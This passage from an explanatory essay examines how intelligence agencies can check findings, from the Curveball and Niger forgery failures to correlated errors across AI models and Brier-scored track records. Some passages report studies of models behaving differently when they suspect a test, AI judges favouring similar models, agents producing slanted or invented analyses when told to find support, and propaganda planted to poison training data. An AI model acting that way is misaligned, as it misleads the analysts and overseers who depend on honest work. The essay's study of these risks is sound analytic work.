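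Some of the other support was genuine but did little to confirm his claims about weapons. Technical intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed, and American contractors found that his design for a mobile plant would work. At a heated meeting in December 2002, the CIA manager Margaret Henoch argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She added that some of his knowledge could have come from public material. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, because a liar who had worked at the site could have described the buildings just as well. A CIA weapons analyst, whose view prevailed, replied that the information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source.

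Satellite images, which were better evidence, contradicted the claim by showing a wall across the route that the mobile plants supposedly took. Analysts set the images aside and suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure meant to deceive the satellites.

Readers of the estimate had little chance of noticing the problem. It called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible. To most readers, the word would suggest that he himself was reliable. The Admiralty system exists to keep those two judgments separate. People inside the agencies made similar assumptions. The DIA unit that circulated the reports saw its job as passing them on and left the checking to analysts. A CIA division chief who heard serious doubts about Curveball thought little of them at first, because he assumed that the case rested on other reporting as well.

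After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified components like those he had described. The trailers were supposed to confirm his reporting, but the claim that they were weapons plants now depended partly on his word. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. In May 2004, the CIA formally declared his reporting fabricated.

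### The Niger documents

Two intelligence reports appeared to support the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, but both came from one foreign service, widely reported to be Italy's. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA reported in October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report, in February 2002, added details, including what was supposedly the agreement's exact wording, but did not independently confirm the first.

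The CIA then sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract, but remembered an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he thought had wanted to discuss uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* note that Wilson's account made the deal more credible to most analysts. State Department analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell. Writing down before the trip what Wilson would find if there were no deal might have made it harder for both groups to claim that his account supported them.

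In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that seemed to record the agreement. State Department analysts soon suspected they were fake. The CIA's nuclear analysts did not get copies for several months and kept reporting the story in the meantime, according to the *Niger Conclusions*. Even once they had the documents, neither they nor their DIA colleagues looked closely enough to see the obvious problems. One document mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA also concluded that its original reports came from the same forgeries.

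According to the Senate committee's report, the United States learned on 4 March 2003 that France's initial assessment, which had seemed to offer separate support, was based on the same documents. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, quotes the passage.

Agreement within the US government was also weaker than it looked, because one agency doubted another's main evidence. The CIA's belief that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme rested mainly on Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought could be used to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's experts doubted that the tubes were for this purpose, but they still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, partly because of the Niger reports.

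The forgery did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium in Niger. When evidence turns out to be worthless, the analyst should return to the probability that the remaining evidence supports, which may be well above zero. A British inquiry found in 2004 that Britain had credible intelligence from several sources that Iraqi officials had sought uranium there in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. But by June 2003 the CIA no longer thought it had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

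### Why corroboration often fails

Many true findings have only one possible source. If a leader tells one adviser about a planned attack, and the adviser tells an informant, no satellite can confirm the conversation. An AI that reads 20,000 reports is useful partly because it can pick out the one that mentions something nobody else has noticed. If the agency discarded every finding without a second source, it would lose such reports and favour subjects that are easy to observe, such as buildings and ships, over plans and intentions. The agency would do better to pass these findings on, stating clearly that nothing else supports them.

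A source's silence is hard to interpret because it matters only if the source would probably have noticed the move. In the example, if a source that detects 90 percent of real moves looks and reports nothing, the chance of a move falls from 50 to 10 percent. If the source detects only 20 percent of moves and seldom raises false alarms, its silence lowers the chance only to about 45 percent. A satellite that never passed over the site provides no information. An analyst who writes "no other reporting" should therefore say which sources had a real chance to see the move.

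Analysts also tend to look for agreement more readily than contradiction, and the possibility of deception makes this worse. When satellites failed to find a mobile weapons plant at a site near Baghdad, American analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it. The assumption had some basis, since Iraq had hidden weapons work before. But if a picture of the plant would have made the story more likely, a picture without it had to make the story less likely, though perhaps only very slightly if Iraq was skilled at hiding such plants. An agency could ask a second analyst to look only for evidence that a finding is false.

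Secrecy can hide the fact that two reports share an original source. Agencies divide sensitive material into compartments and conceal the names of their informants, so two reports may describe the same informant in different words. ICD 206 encourages analysts to state which sources corroborate each other, but they can judge this only from what they are allowed to see. In early 2001, CIA weapons analysts saw messages describing Curveball as "out of control", but analysts at other agencies did not. An AI with access to only some compartments would have the same limitation, and giving it access to all of them would create a serious security risk. It might be safer for an officer who knows the sources' identities to tell the analyst only whether two reports share an original source.

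## Can a second AI model or the open web confirm a finding?

Having a second AI model reread the reports can show at most that the first model read them correctly, not that the reports were true. This check is cheap and takes seconds even for a stack of reports, but it helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

### When both models are wrong

Suppose two models each misread 10 percent of reports. If their errors are independent, both misread 1 percent of reports (0.1 × 0.1). If the second model also misreads 60 percent of the reports that the first misreads, both misread 6 percent (0.1 × 0.6). An analyst who accepts whatever the models agree on could then let through six times as many errors.

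The general formula, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models that accept the same false claim, is:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If both error rates are 10 percent, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

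| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Most average correlations researchers measured in 2026 were between about 0.25 and 0.55, so the 6 percent in the example is somewhat pessimistic.

The overlap makes a second model's agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the first model was right to say the reports describe a move. Each model wrongly sees a move in 10 percent of the cases where the reports describe none, and misses 10 percent of the real ones. If their errors were independent, the second model's agreement would raise the chance from 50 to 90 percent. With the 60 percent overlap, the chance would rise only to about 61 percent.

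### Why models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text. If the web contains little writing in a dialect, every model will probably be weak in it, and a common online misconception can end up in all of them. Training methods are similar too, and some developers train new models partly on the output of older ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Its preliminary results suggest that a different internal design may not be enough to make a model's errors distinctive.

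Models can also share errors because of how an agency uses them. Two models with web search may retrieve the same faulty article, and two models with the same prompt will overlook whatever it doesn't ask for. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Four models looked for numerical limits on company debt in 15,600 annual filings. They all had the same instructions and saw the same passages, about an eighth of a typical document, which a keyword filter had selected.

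Gun then had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the filings in full. Where all four original models had found a limit, the full reading nearly always confirmed it, in 138 of 140 filings. Where all four had found none, it turned up a limit in 16 of 220. Gun estimates that the four models together missed about one in eight of the filings that stated a limit. All 16 misses came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages the filter selected or which kinds of clause the prompt asked for. (The full readings were also by AI, so they could have missed some limits too.)

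Agreement between the models could not reveal these misses. Each model's answer can be written as the truth, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error of its own. Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels both the truth and the shared error. Gun tested this by changing one shared rule, so that debt contracts attached to a filing counted as well as its main text. The share of filings in which each model found limits then rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

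An intelligence agency could easily make the same mistake. If its software gives the models only the paragraphs that mention ships or weapons, no model will receive a sentence about harbour pilots' leave, and every model will classify the report as routine.

### How similar the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average in the first set, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

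Unlike the 60 percent in the example above, this figure measures how often two models' answers match when both are wrong. It doesn't give the chance that the second model is wrong. Both numbers matter to an analyst, because two models that misread a report in different ways will at least disagree.

In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed.

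Goel and colleagues designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. In its general form it is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example with 10 percent error rates, two independent models would both be right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent, so they would be expected to agree 82 percent of the time. With the 60 percent overlap, they agree 92 percent of the time, and the similarity is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. For questions with several options, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared each model only with other developers' models.

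Checking with better models can still leave fewer shared errors, even if the models' errors are highly correlated. If two models are each wrong on only 2 percent of reports, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, both are wrong on about 1.6 percent, much less than in the earlier example. But the second model would be right on only about a fifth of the reports the first got wrong, so it would add little.

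A model can also be biased when it grades another model's work. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

Larger panels have not solved this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to classify whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. The formula that reduces 300 bunched reports to 63 independent ones gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, for the nine models. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above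 about 2.6.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and "wrong" means disagreeing with most of 100 people. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a second task with clearer answers. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are about a year old.

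In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2 percent, so those correlations can understate how often a whole group fails together.

The format of the task also mattered. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There were almost no questions that every model got wrong with the options, but 10 that every model got wrong without them. Reading an intelligence report is much more like answering without options, since nobody gives the model a list of possible meanings that includes the right one.

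### The case for using several models

A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right 91 percent of the time when all nine models agreed and 63 percent when at least one disagreed. An agency could therefore send findings to a linguist whenever two models disagree, as long as it doesn't treat the findings they agree on as confirmed.

Combining models can also improve accuracy if their errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a majority vote of independently trained models can pick out correct answers better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning, and that the decisive factor is how much the models' errors differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models whose writing differed most in structure.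 Majority voting in these groups produced a small but real gain, with 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

Combining models carelessly can make results worse, because weaker models may outvote a stronger one. When Chen combined models in threes, the majority vote did worse on average than the best of the three. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

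Relying on one model may also lead a whole agency towards the most common interpretation of events, even though analytic standards call for alternatives. Using several models alongside human judgment might keep more interpretations under consideration, but the correlation results suggest that the human judgment matters more. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models.

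Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, partly by training simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it judged a claim true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

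*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that an auditor from another model family was no more independent. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Pairing a model that tended not to commit to a verdict with one that usually did worked better, though the study tried only six combinations.

An agency would do better to measure the overlap on its own material, using its spot-checks. Whenever a linguist finds an error, the agency can run a second model on the same original and record whether it makes the same mistake. If the second model repeats 60 of the first 100 errors, the true overlap is probably between about 50 and 69 percent.

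Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require a linguist. The agency asks both models to judge a claim and its exact opposite separately, such as "the workshop had moved by 15 March" and "the workshop had not moved by 15 March". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so models trained to be consistent may pass easily and still be wrong.

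Changing what the second model reads and what its prompt asks for probably helps more. Some of the shared misses in Gun's test came from the choice of passages, and others came from the instructions or the rules for processing the models' answers. The second model should therefore get the full original reports and its own prompt, but not the first model's answer.

### Running the analysis many times

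An agency can also run an analysis hundreds of times to see whether the result changes. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this with almost 5,000 runs in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They gave each AI agent one of three datasets, a hypothesis to test and the exact quantity to estimate. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people who watch more television news have policy views closer to their stated ideology.

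The agents made all the other decisions themselves. On the television question, for example, they differed in which other factors to adjust for, which statistical method to use, how to calculate the uncertainty, and whether to combine surveys from different years. Some runs found a positive effect and others a negative one, even among those that passed an audit.

The researchers also varied the instructions and the model, using four models in all. Some agents had neutral instructions, while others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. Two other versions told the agents to search for supporting results, and the more extreme one said that the user did not care how. From the most sceptical instructions to the most extreme, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Describing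 the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. An analyst who asks an AI to "find evidence that the workshop moved" therefore has more reason to worry than one who only mentions expecting a move.

An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, and rejected a third of the runs. It looked for invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing measures of uncertainty. It rejected 53 to 57 percent of the runs with instructions to find support, compared with 21 to 23 percent of the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it, because many of the slanted analyses were defensible individually. The auditor also missed some runs that confused the direction of the effect. This error occurred in under 1 percent of analyses, and the researchers corrected it with a simple rule.

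The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models under test. It rejected 18 percent of Sonnet 4.5's runs and 26 to 48 percent of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, but given what Goel and colleagues found about AI judges, the auditor may also have overlooked mistakes of the kind it makes.

Repeated runs are a good way for an intelligence agency to find out which choices in an analysis its result depends on. The agency could rerun the earlier analysis of shifts in wording that seem to come before troop movements, using different start dates and different definitions of a shift. If the pattern appears only when the data start in January, the analyst should be much less confident in it. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of results along with the exact prompts, which would stop anyone from quietly choosing the most convenient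 run.

But even if all 500 runs find the pattern, they add no evidence about the world, because they all start from the same reports. If an adversary planted some of those reports, the pattern could appear in every run, whatever the method.

An analyst learns even less by asking the same model the same question again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined hard science questions that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had answered 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, but they can still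 give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### AI-written and planted text on the web

An analyst who doesn't trust a second model may search the web for support, but AI errors can turn up there too. Suppose a local newspaper reports that the workshop is under repair, and a news site uses a commercial AI model to translate the article. If that model mistranslates the same dialect word as the agency's model, the site will report that the workshop has "relocated". Other sites may copy the story. These reports will all seem to confirm the agency's finding independently, because the finding is secret and the sites couldn't have copied it.

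Machine errors can last a long time once they are in print. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to the digitisation of papers from the 1950s, when software apparently joined words from two neighbouring columns. The term later appeared in about 20 scientific papers, probably in part because of a confusion between two similar Persian words, and several commercial language models reproduced it. Someone who found it in a paper and then asked a chatbot about it could easily have thought it was genuine.

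Propagandists can also plant false stories for AI models to train on. The best-known case is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model for European languages, reports that VIGINUM found more than 190 websites in the network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed to fill AI training data rather than attract human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

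Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 and found they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that about 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation. Another finding was that 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning.

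Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about 15 false stories that the network had already spread, and it wrote some prompts as if the story were true or as if the user wanted to promote it. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots cited such sites mainly because they could find little else on the subject. That would reassure most users more than intelligence analysts, who often search for obscure places and events. If only a few web pages mention the hill site, a propagandist could supply most of them.

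Neither test shows how much of the effect came from training, since a chatbot with web search can also find the network's articles when answering a question. An agency can reduce both risks by blocking known propaganda sites. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from their training data, along with others under European Union sanctions. But a blocklist misses new sites and copies of the stories posted elsewhere. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites a 2025 report by the Digital Forensic Research Lab that found references to the network on Wikipedia, on X and in the output of language models. If an analyst finds a false story on Wikipedia and a chatbot then repeats it, both may have taken it from the same site.

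### Tracing a web page to its origin

Analysts use provenance checks to try to establish where a page's content came from and when it first appeared. They can follow the links and named sources in an article, search for identical sentences on other sites, and look for older copies of its photographs. Five articles that share a paragraph and a photograph probably have one origin.

Dates can rule out some kinds of copying. If a page appeared on 3 March and a partner service first mentioned the move on 5 March, the page was not copied from the partner's report. Both could still be based on what the truck driver said. A website can put a false date on its articles, so a copy in an independent web archive is better evidence. The copy shows only that the page existed by the day the archive saved it, and the archive may have no copy of an obscure page.

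Some cameras and editing programs add a signed record to an image, showing which device or software produced it and how it was edited. An intact record can help confirm that a photograph of the hill site came from a particular camera. It can't show that the trucks in the picture were carrying machine tools, or that nobody staged the scene. Many websites remove these records when users upload images, so a missing record is not a sign of forgery.

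Text is harder to trace, because an AI can rewrite or translate an article until no sentence matches the original. Software that tries to detect AI writing flags some human writing and misses some AI writing. Even a correct result often doesn't show whether the article is true, since a reporter who visited the plant may have used AI to polish the article, and a person may have written a false story without any help.

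If the analyst can't trace a page's information, they should allow for the chance that it repeats a source they already have. In the workshop example, a second source with an even chance of being a repeat raised the probability of a move from 50 to only 63 percent. An anonymous web page that appeared after the first reports and cites no source of its own may well justify a smaller increase.

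## What if no one can check the finding by hand?

An AI may find a pattern across millions of reports, read every report correctly, and make a claim that no other source covers. A linguist who rereads the reports will find no mistake, and a second model reading the same reports adds little evidence. The agency can still test predictions based on the pattern and check how often the AI has been right before.

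### A false pattern in accurate reports

The AI in the example reads 20,000 reports a day, or about 3.6 million in six months. Suppose troops left a garrison four times in those months, and the AI looks for phrases that became more common in the week before each departure. It finds that mentions of family visits became more common before all four departures. The explanation seems obvious, since soldiers might well see their relatives before they leave.

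The agency draws 300 of the reports at random, and its linguists find no errors. Every family visit the AI counted in them appears in the original. But the pattern could still be luck. Suppose any given phrase is unusually common in 1 week out of 10, for reasons unrelated to the army. The chance that it is unusually common before all four departures is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the AI compared 50,000 phrases, about five would fit all four departures by luck. If the AI had reported "roof repairs" instead, an analyst could probably have explained that too.

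The spot-check makes widespread mistranslation unlikely, but it can't distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence, because the reports would be just as accurate in both cases. Imagery doesn't help either, since it shows only the four departures the AI started from. And no informant is likely to have noticed how often people mention family visits.

Hiding some of the departures from the AI would not solve the problem, because four departures don't contain enough information to pick out one phrase from 50,000. If the AI looked for phrases that fitted the first two, it would find about 500 that did so by chance (50,000 × 0.1²), and about five of those would also fit the two hidden ones.

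A pattern can also be genuine and still mislead. Suppose an intercepted call hinted at each departure in advance, and the agency responded by asking its sources in the garrison town for more reports. Mentions of family visits would then increase because the agency already suspected a departure. Predictions based on them would keep coming true, but analysts would learn nothing new. To test for this, the agency could count mentions of family visits as a share of each town's reports instead of in total.

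### Is the AI like a human source?

For patterns like this, SCSP proposed treating the AI as a source and judging it on its past performance. Decision-makers already depend on work they could not repeat, since, as Martin puts it, they delegate "their senses and sense-making" to intelligence services.

In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears, all former national security officers, draw on experience to compare AI models to informants. Two of them handled well-placed, articulate informants. Senior analysts loved the informants' reports, which proved right for months. But the informants had learned what their handlers wanted to hear, and they filled gaps in their information with plausible guesses. O'Neil and colleagues see a similar danger in fluent AI models, because training has rewarded the models for pleasing their users. They would ask the same questions about any model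 that a handler asks about an informant, including how it has done on this specific kind of task and whether it admits when it doesn't know something.

The comparison is limited because a model, unlike an informant who has been right for ten years, can be replaced overnight by its supplier. O'Neil and colleagues would treat an updated model as a new source and test it again. An agency could ease the transition by running the old and new versions on the same questions for a while. Even an unchanged model can get worse as the world changes. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, cites work by Vela and colleagues in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 percent of cases.

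A model's errors also spread further than an informant's, which usually mislead only the few desks that receive the reports. A model has the same blind spot on every desk that uses it, so twenty correct predictions from twenty desks may amount to far fewer than twenty independent tests. But an agency can run a model on thousands of old cases, which it couldn't do with an informant, and once it finds an error it can search for the same error everywhere.

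A good record on one task may not carry over to another. This is also true of informants, but their handlers usually know why. A naval clerk who sees the ships but never the budget is reliable only about the ships. The limits of a model's competence are much harder to predict. An AI that translates harbour reports well may be poor at inferring troop movements from them. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that people can check, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. A record is much easier to build on puzzles, and an agency should be wary of relying on that record to trust an answer to a mystery.

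### Tests on past cases

An agency can build a track record most quickly from closed cases, meaning past events whose outcome it knows. It gives the AI only the reports from before the event and asks what will happen.

Testing a model on past events is unreliable if its training data include the outcome. If an agency gave a current model the reporting up to January 2022 and asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine, a correct answer would not show that the model can analyze the reporting, because its training data include the invasion. Changing the names and dates may not disguise such a famous case. It is safer to use events that happened after the training data end, or events that never became public. The files given to the model can also contain the answer, for example if someone added a note to a report years later.

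The test also needs cases in which nothing happened. Agencies probably keep many more records on invasions than on quiet weeks, so an AI that always predicts trouble could score very well on cases drawn from their archives.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on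 whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

Those tests didn't involve reading intelligence reports, but they suggest that a score on closed cases could be too low or too high, depending on how the model interprets the exercise. Sampling real work after it is done avoids much of this uncertainty, because the AI did the sampled work under the same conditions as the rest. For patterns, this means scoring the predictions the AI makes in its everyday work as well as those in a special exam. AI developers similarly combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment in addition to running fixed tests.

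### Scoring dated predictions

Predictions about the future have the advantage that the model can't have read the outcome. Each one needs a date, a deadline, a probability and an event that will clearly either happen or not, such as "at least 500 soldiers will leave the garrison by 14 March".

The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single prediction it is

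(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a whole record is the average, and lower is better.

| Stated chance of a departure | Score if the troops leave | Score if they stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The score penalises both exaggeration and excessive caution. If the true chance of a departure is q, the expected score works out as

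(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The q(1 − q) term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The (p − q)² term is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one. An AI that calls every 70 percent chance a certainty therefore scores worse on average than one that states 70 percent.

The agency also needs a baseline to compare the score with. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25, but that is very easy to beat when events are rare. If troops leave in 1 week out of 10, someone who knows only that and answers 10 percent every week will score 0.09 on average (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01). An AI that scored 0.09 would therefore have added nothing, even though its score is much better than 0.25.

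O'Neil and colleagues recommend recording the question, the exact prompt, the output, which parts seemed reliable, what the analyst concluded and what the organisation did, then checking later whether the AI's analysis held up. They consider this review the step that organisations most consistently skip. The review should also cover departures that the AI failed to predict, since a source that warns only when it is nearly certain can be right every time it warns and still miss most of what matters.

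Some outcomes remain ambiguous even with perfect records. If the agency warns of an attack and none comes after the government reinforces the border, the prediction counts as wrong even though it may have been right. Dstl makes the general point that people rarely know what would have happened if they had acted differently.

### How much does a perfect record prove?

Suppose the AI makes 20 predictions and all of them come true. We can then be 95 percent confident only that the AI is right at least about 86 percent of the time, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This is the same calculation as for a clean sample of reports. One miss in 20 would lower the 86 percent to about 78 percent.

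To support a claim of 95 percent accuracy, the AI would need 59 correct predictions in a row. At one prediction a week, that would take more than a year, and the agency may well have replaced the model by then. When Dstl's researchers tried to measure whether AI helped analysts, they also often had too little data for statistically significant results.

The 86 percent figure also assumes that the 20 predictions are independent. Twenty predictions about one border dispute might all be right for a single reason. They might also be easy to get right. If troops leave in 1 week out of 10, someone who always predicts that they will stay has a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

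### Collecting new evidence to test a pattern

The agency can test a single pattern without waiting for a long record. In the example, suppose the AI's list contains one phrase that does predict departures, along with the five that fitted by luck. The odds that "family visits" is the real one are then 1 to 5. To test it, the agency writes down the phrase and watches the garrison by satellite.

For simplicity, we assume that a genuine warning sign appears before every departure. A phrase that matched the earlier departures by luck has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing before the next one. If mentions of family visits increase before a fifth departure, the odds that they are a genuine warning sign rise tenfold to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If they also increase before a sixth, the odds become 20 to 1, or 95 percent. At the earlier rate of four departures in six months, two more would take about three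 months.

The satellite should also photograph the garrison in some weeks when the phrase is no more common than usual, and the people who read the images should not know which weeks are which. Otherwise they may look harder for trucks when they expect a departure. If troops leave just as often in the other weeks, the phrase has no value as a warning.

New collection can also test the supposed explanation. If soldiers see their families before leaving, buses and trains to the garrison town should be fuller in those weeks. Bus timetables and ticket sales wouldn't prove that the phrase predicts departures, but if passenger numbers never changed, the analyst would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

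### What should decision-makers hear about it?

The Alan Turing Institute study looked at how officials respond to findings like this. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. Hughes and colleagues drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials responded to invented results from a machine-learning system.

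The officials scrutinised the AI's results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They all disliked having to rely on a model that nobody could interpret, and asked for corroboration from sources that people could understand. They trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes. They saw the results as useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to look next, but not enough on their own for high-stakes action.

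The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, which affected both the discussion and the decisions. Those who knew most about AI led the conversation, and those who knew less were left out of parts of it. One admitted to knowing too little about AI to decide with any confidence. This was a single exercise with an imaginary system, and Hughes and colleagues note that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. People may be less cautious in a real crisis, when there is no time to ask for more evidence.

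People in the study generally thought that most finished products need only a note that AI was used. The analyst is still responsible for examining the model's error rates and accounting for them in the judgment. If AI had only a minor role, such as helping to check a source, even mentioning it might confuse readers or lead them to give the tool too much weight. Readers have much more need to know when the judgment depends on AI, because an AI error could then invalidate the whole assessment.

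Hughes and colleagues suggest simplifying the technical details in stages. Analysts would see the model's error rates and where its training data came from. They would reduce these to two measures, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would influence the standard words for probability and confidence that decision-makers read. A single rating would help a busy minister, but it could hide important differences. A model with a long record of mediocre results might get the same rating as one with a short record of excellent results. For a pattern like the one about family visits, "it has correctly predicted two departures since we found it" would be more informative and almost as short.

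The study recommended official guidance on wording and on when to disclose the use of AI, with technical details available on request. It also called for short expert briefings before major decisions, a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, and training for analysts and decision-makers. Two years later, Ellison was still calling for such training. The NGA's label for machine-generated products discloses more than most people in the British study thought necessary, because it shows which steps the machine performed.

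### A lead, evidence or neither?

Most of the officials' objections no longer apply if the agency uses an unverified pattern only as a lead, because a wrong pattern then wastes just some satellite time. SCSP makes a similar allowance for AI that suggests possible scenarios, since its answers need to be plausible more than explainable.

But a lead can still influence people after the evidence turns against it. Hughes and colleagues describe an example in which an AI report predicts an imminent attack. Later human analysis suggests a lower risk, but decision-makers' sense of the threat remains tied to the first report. An agency could reduce this problem by sharing an untested pattern only with the analysts testing it, unless the danger is so urgent that decision-makers need to know at once.

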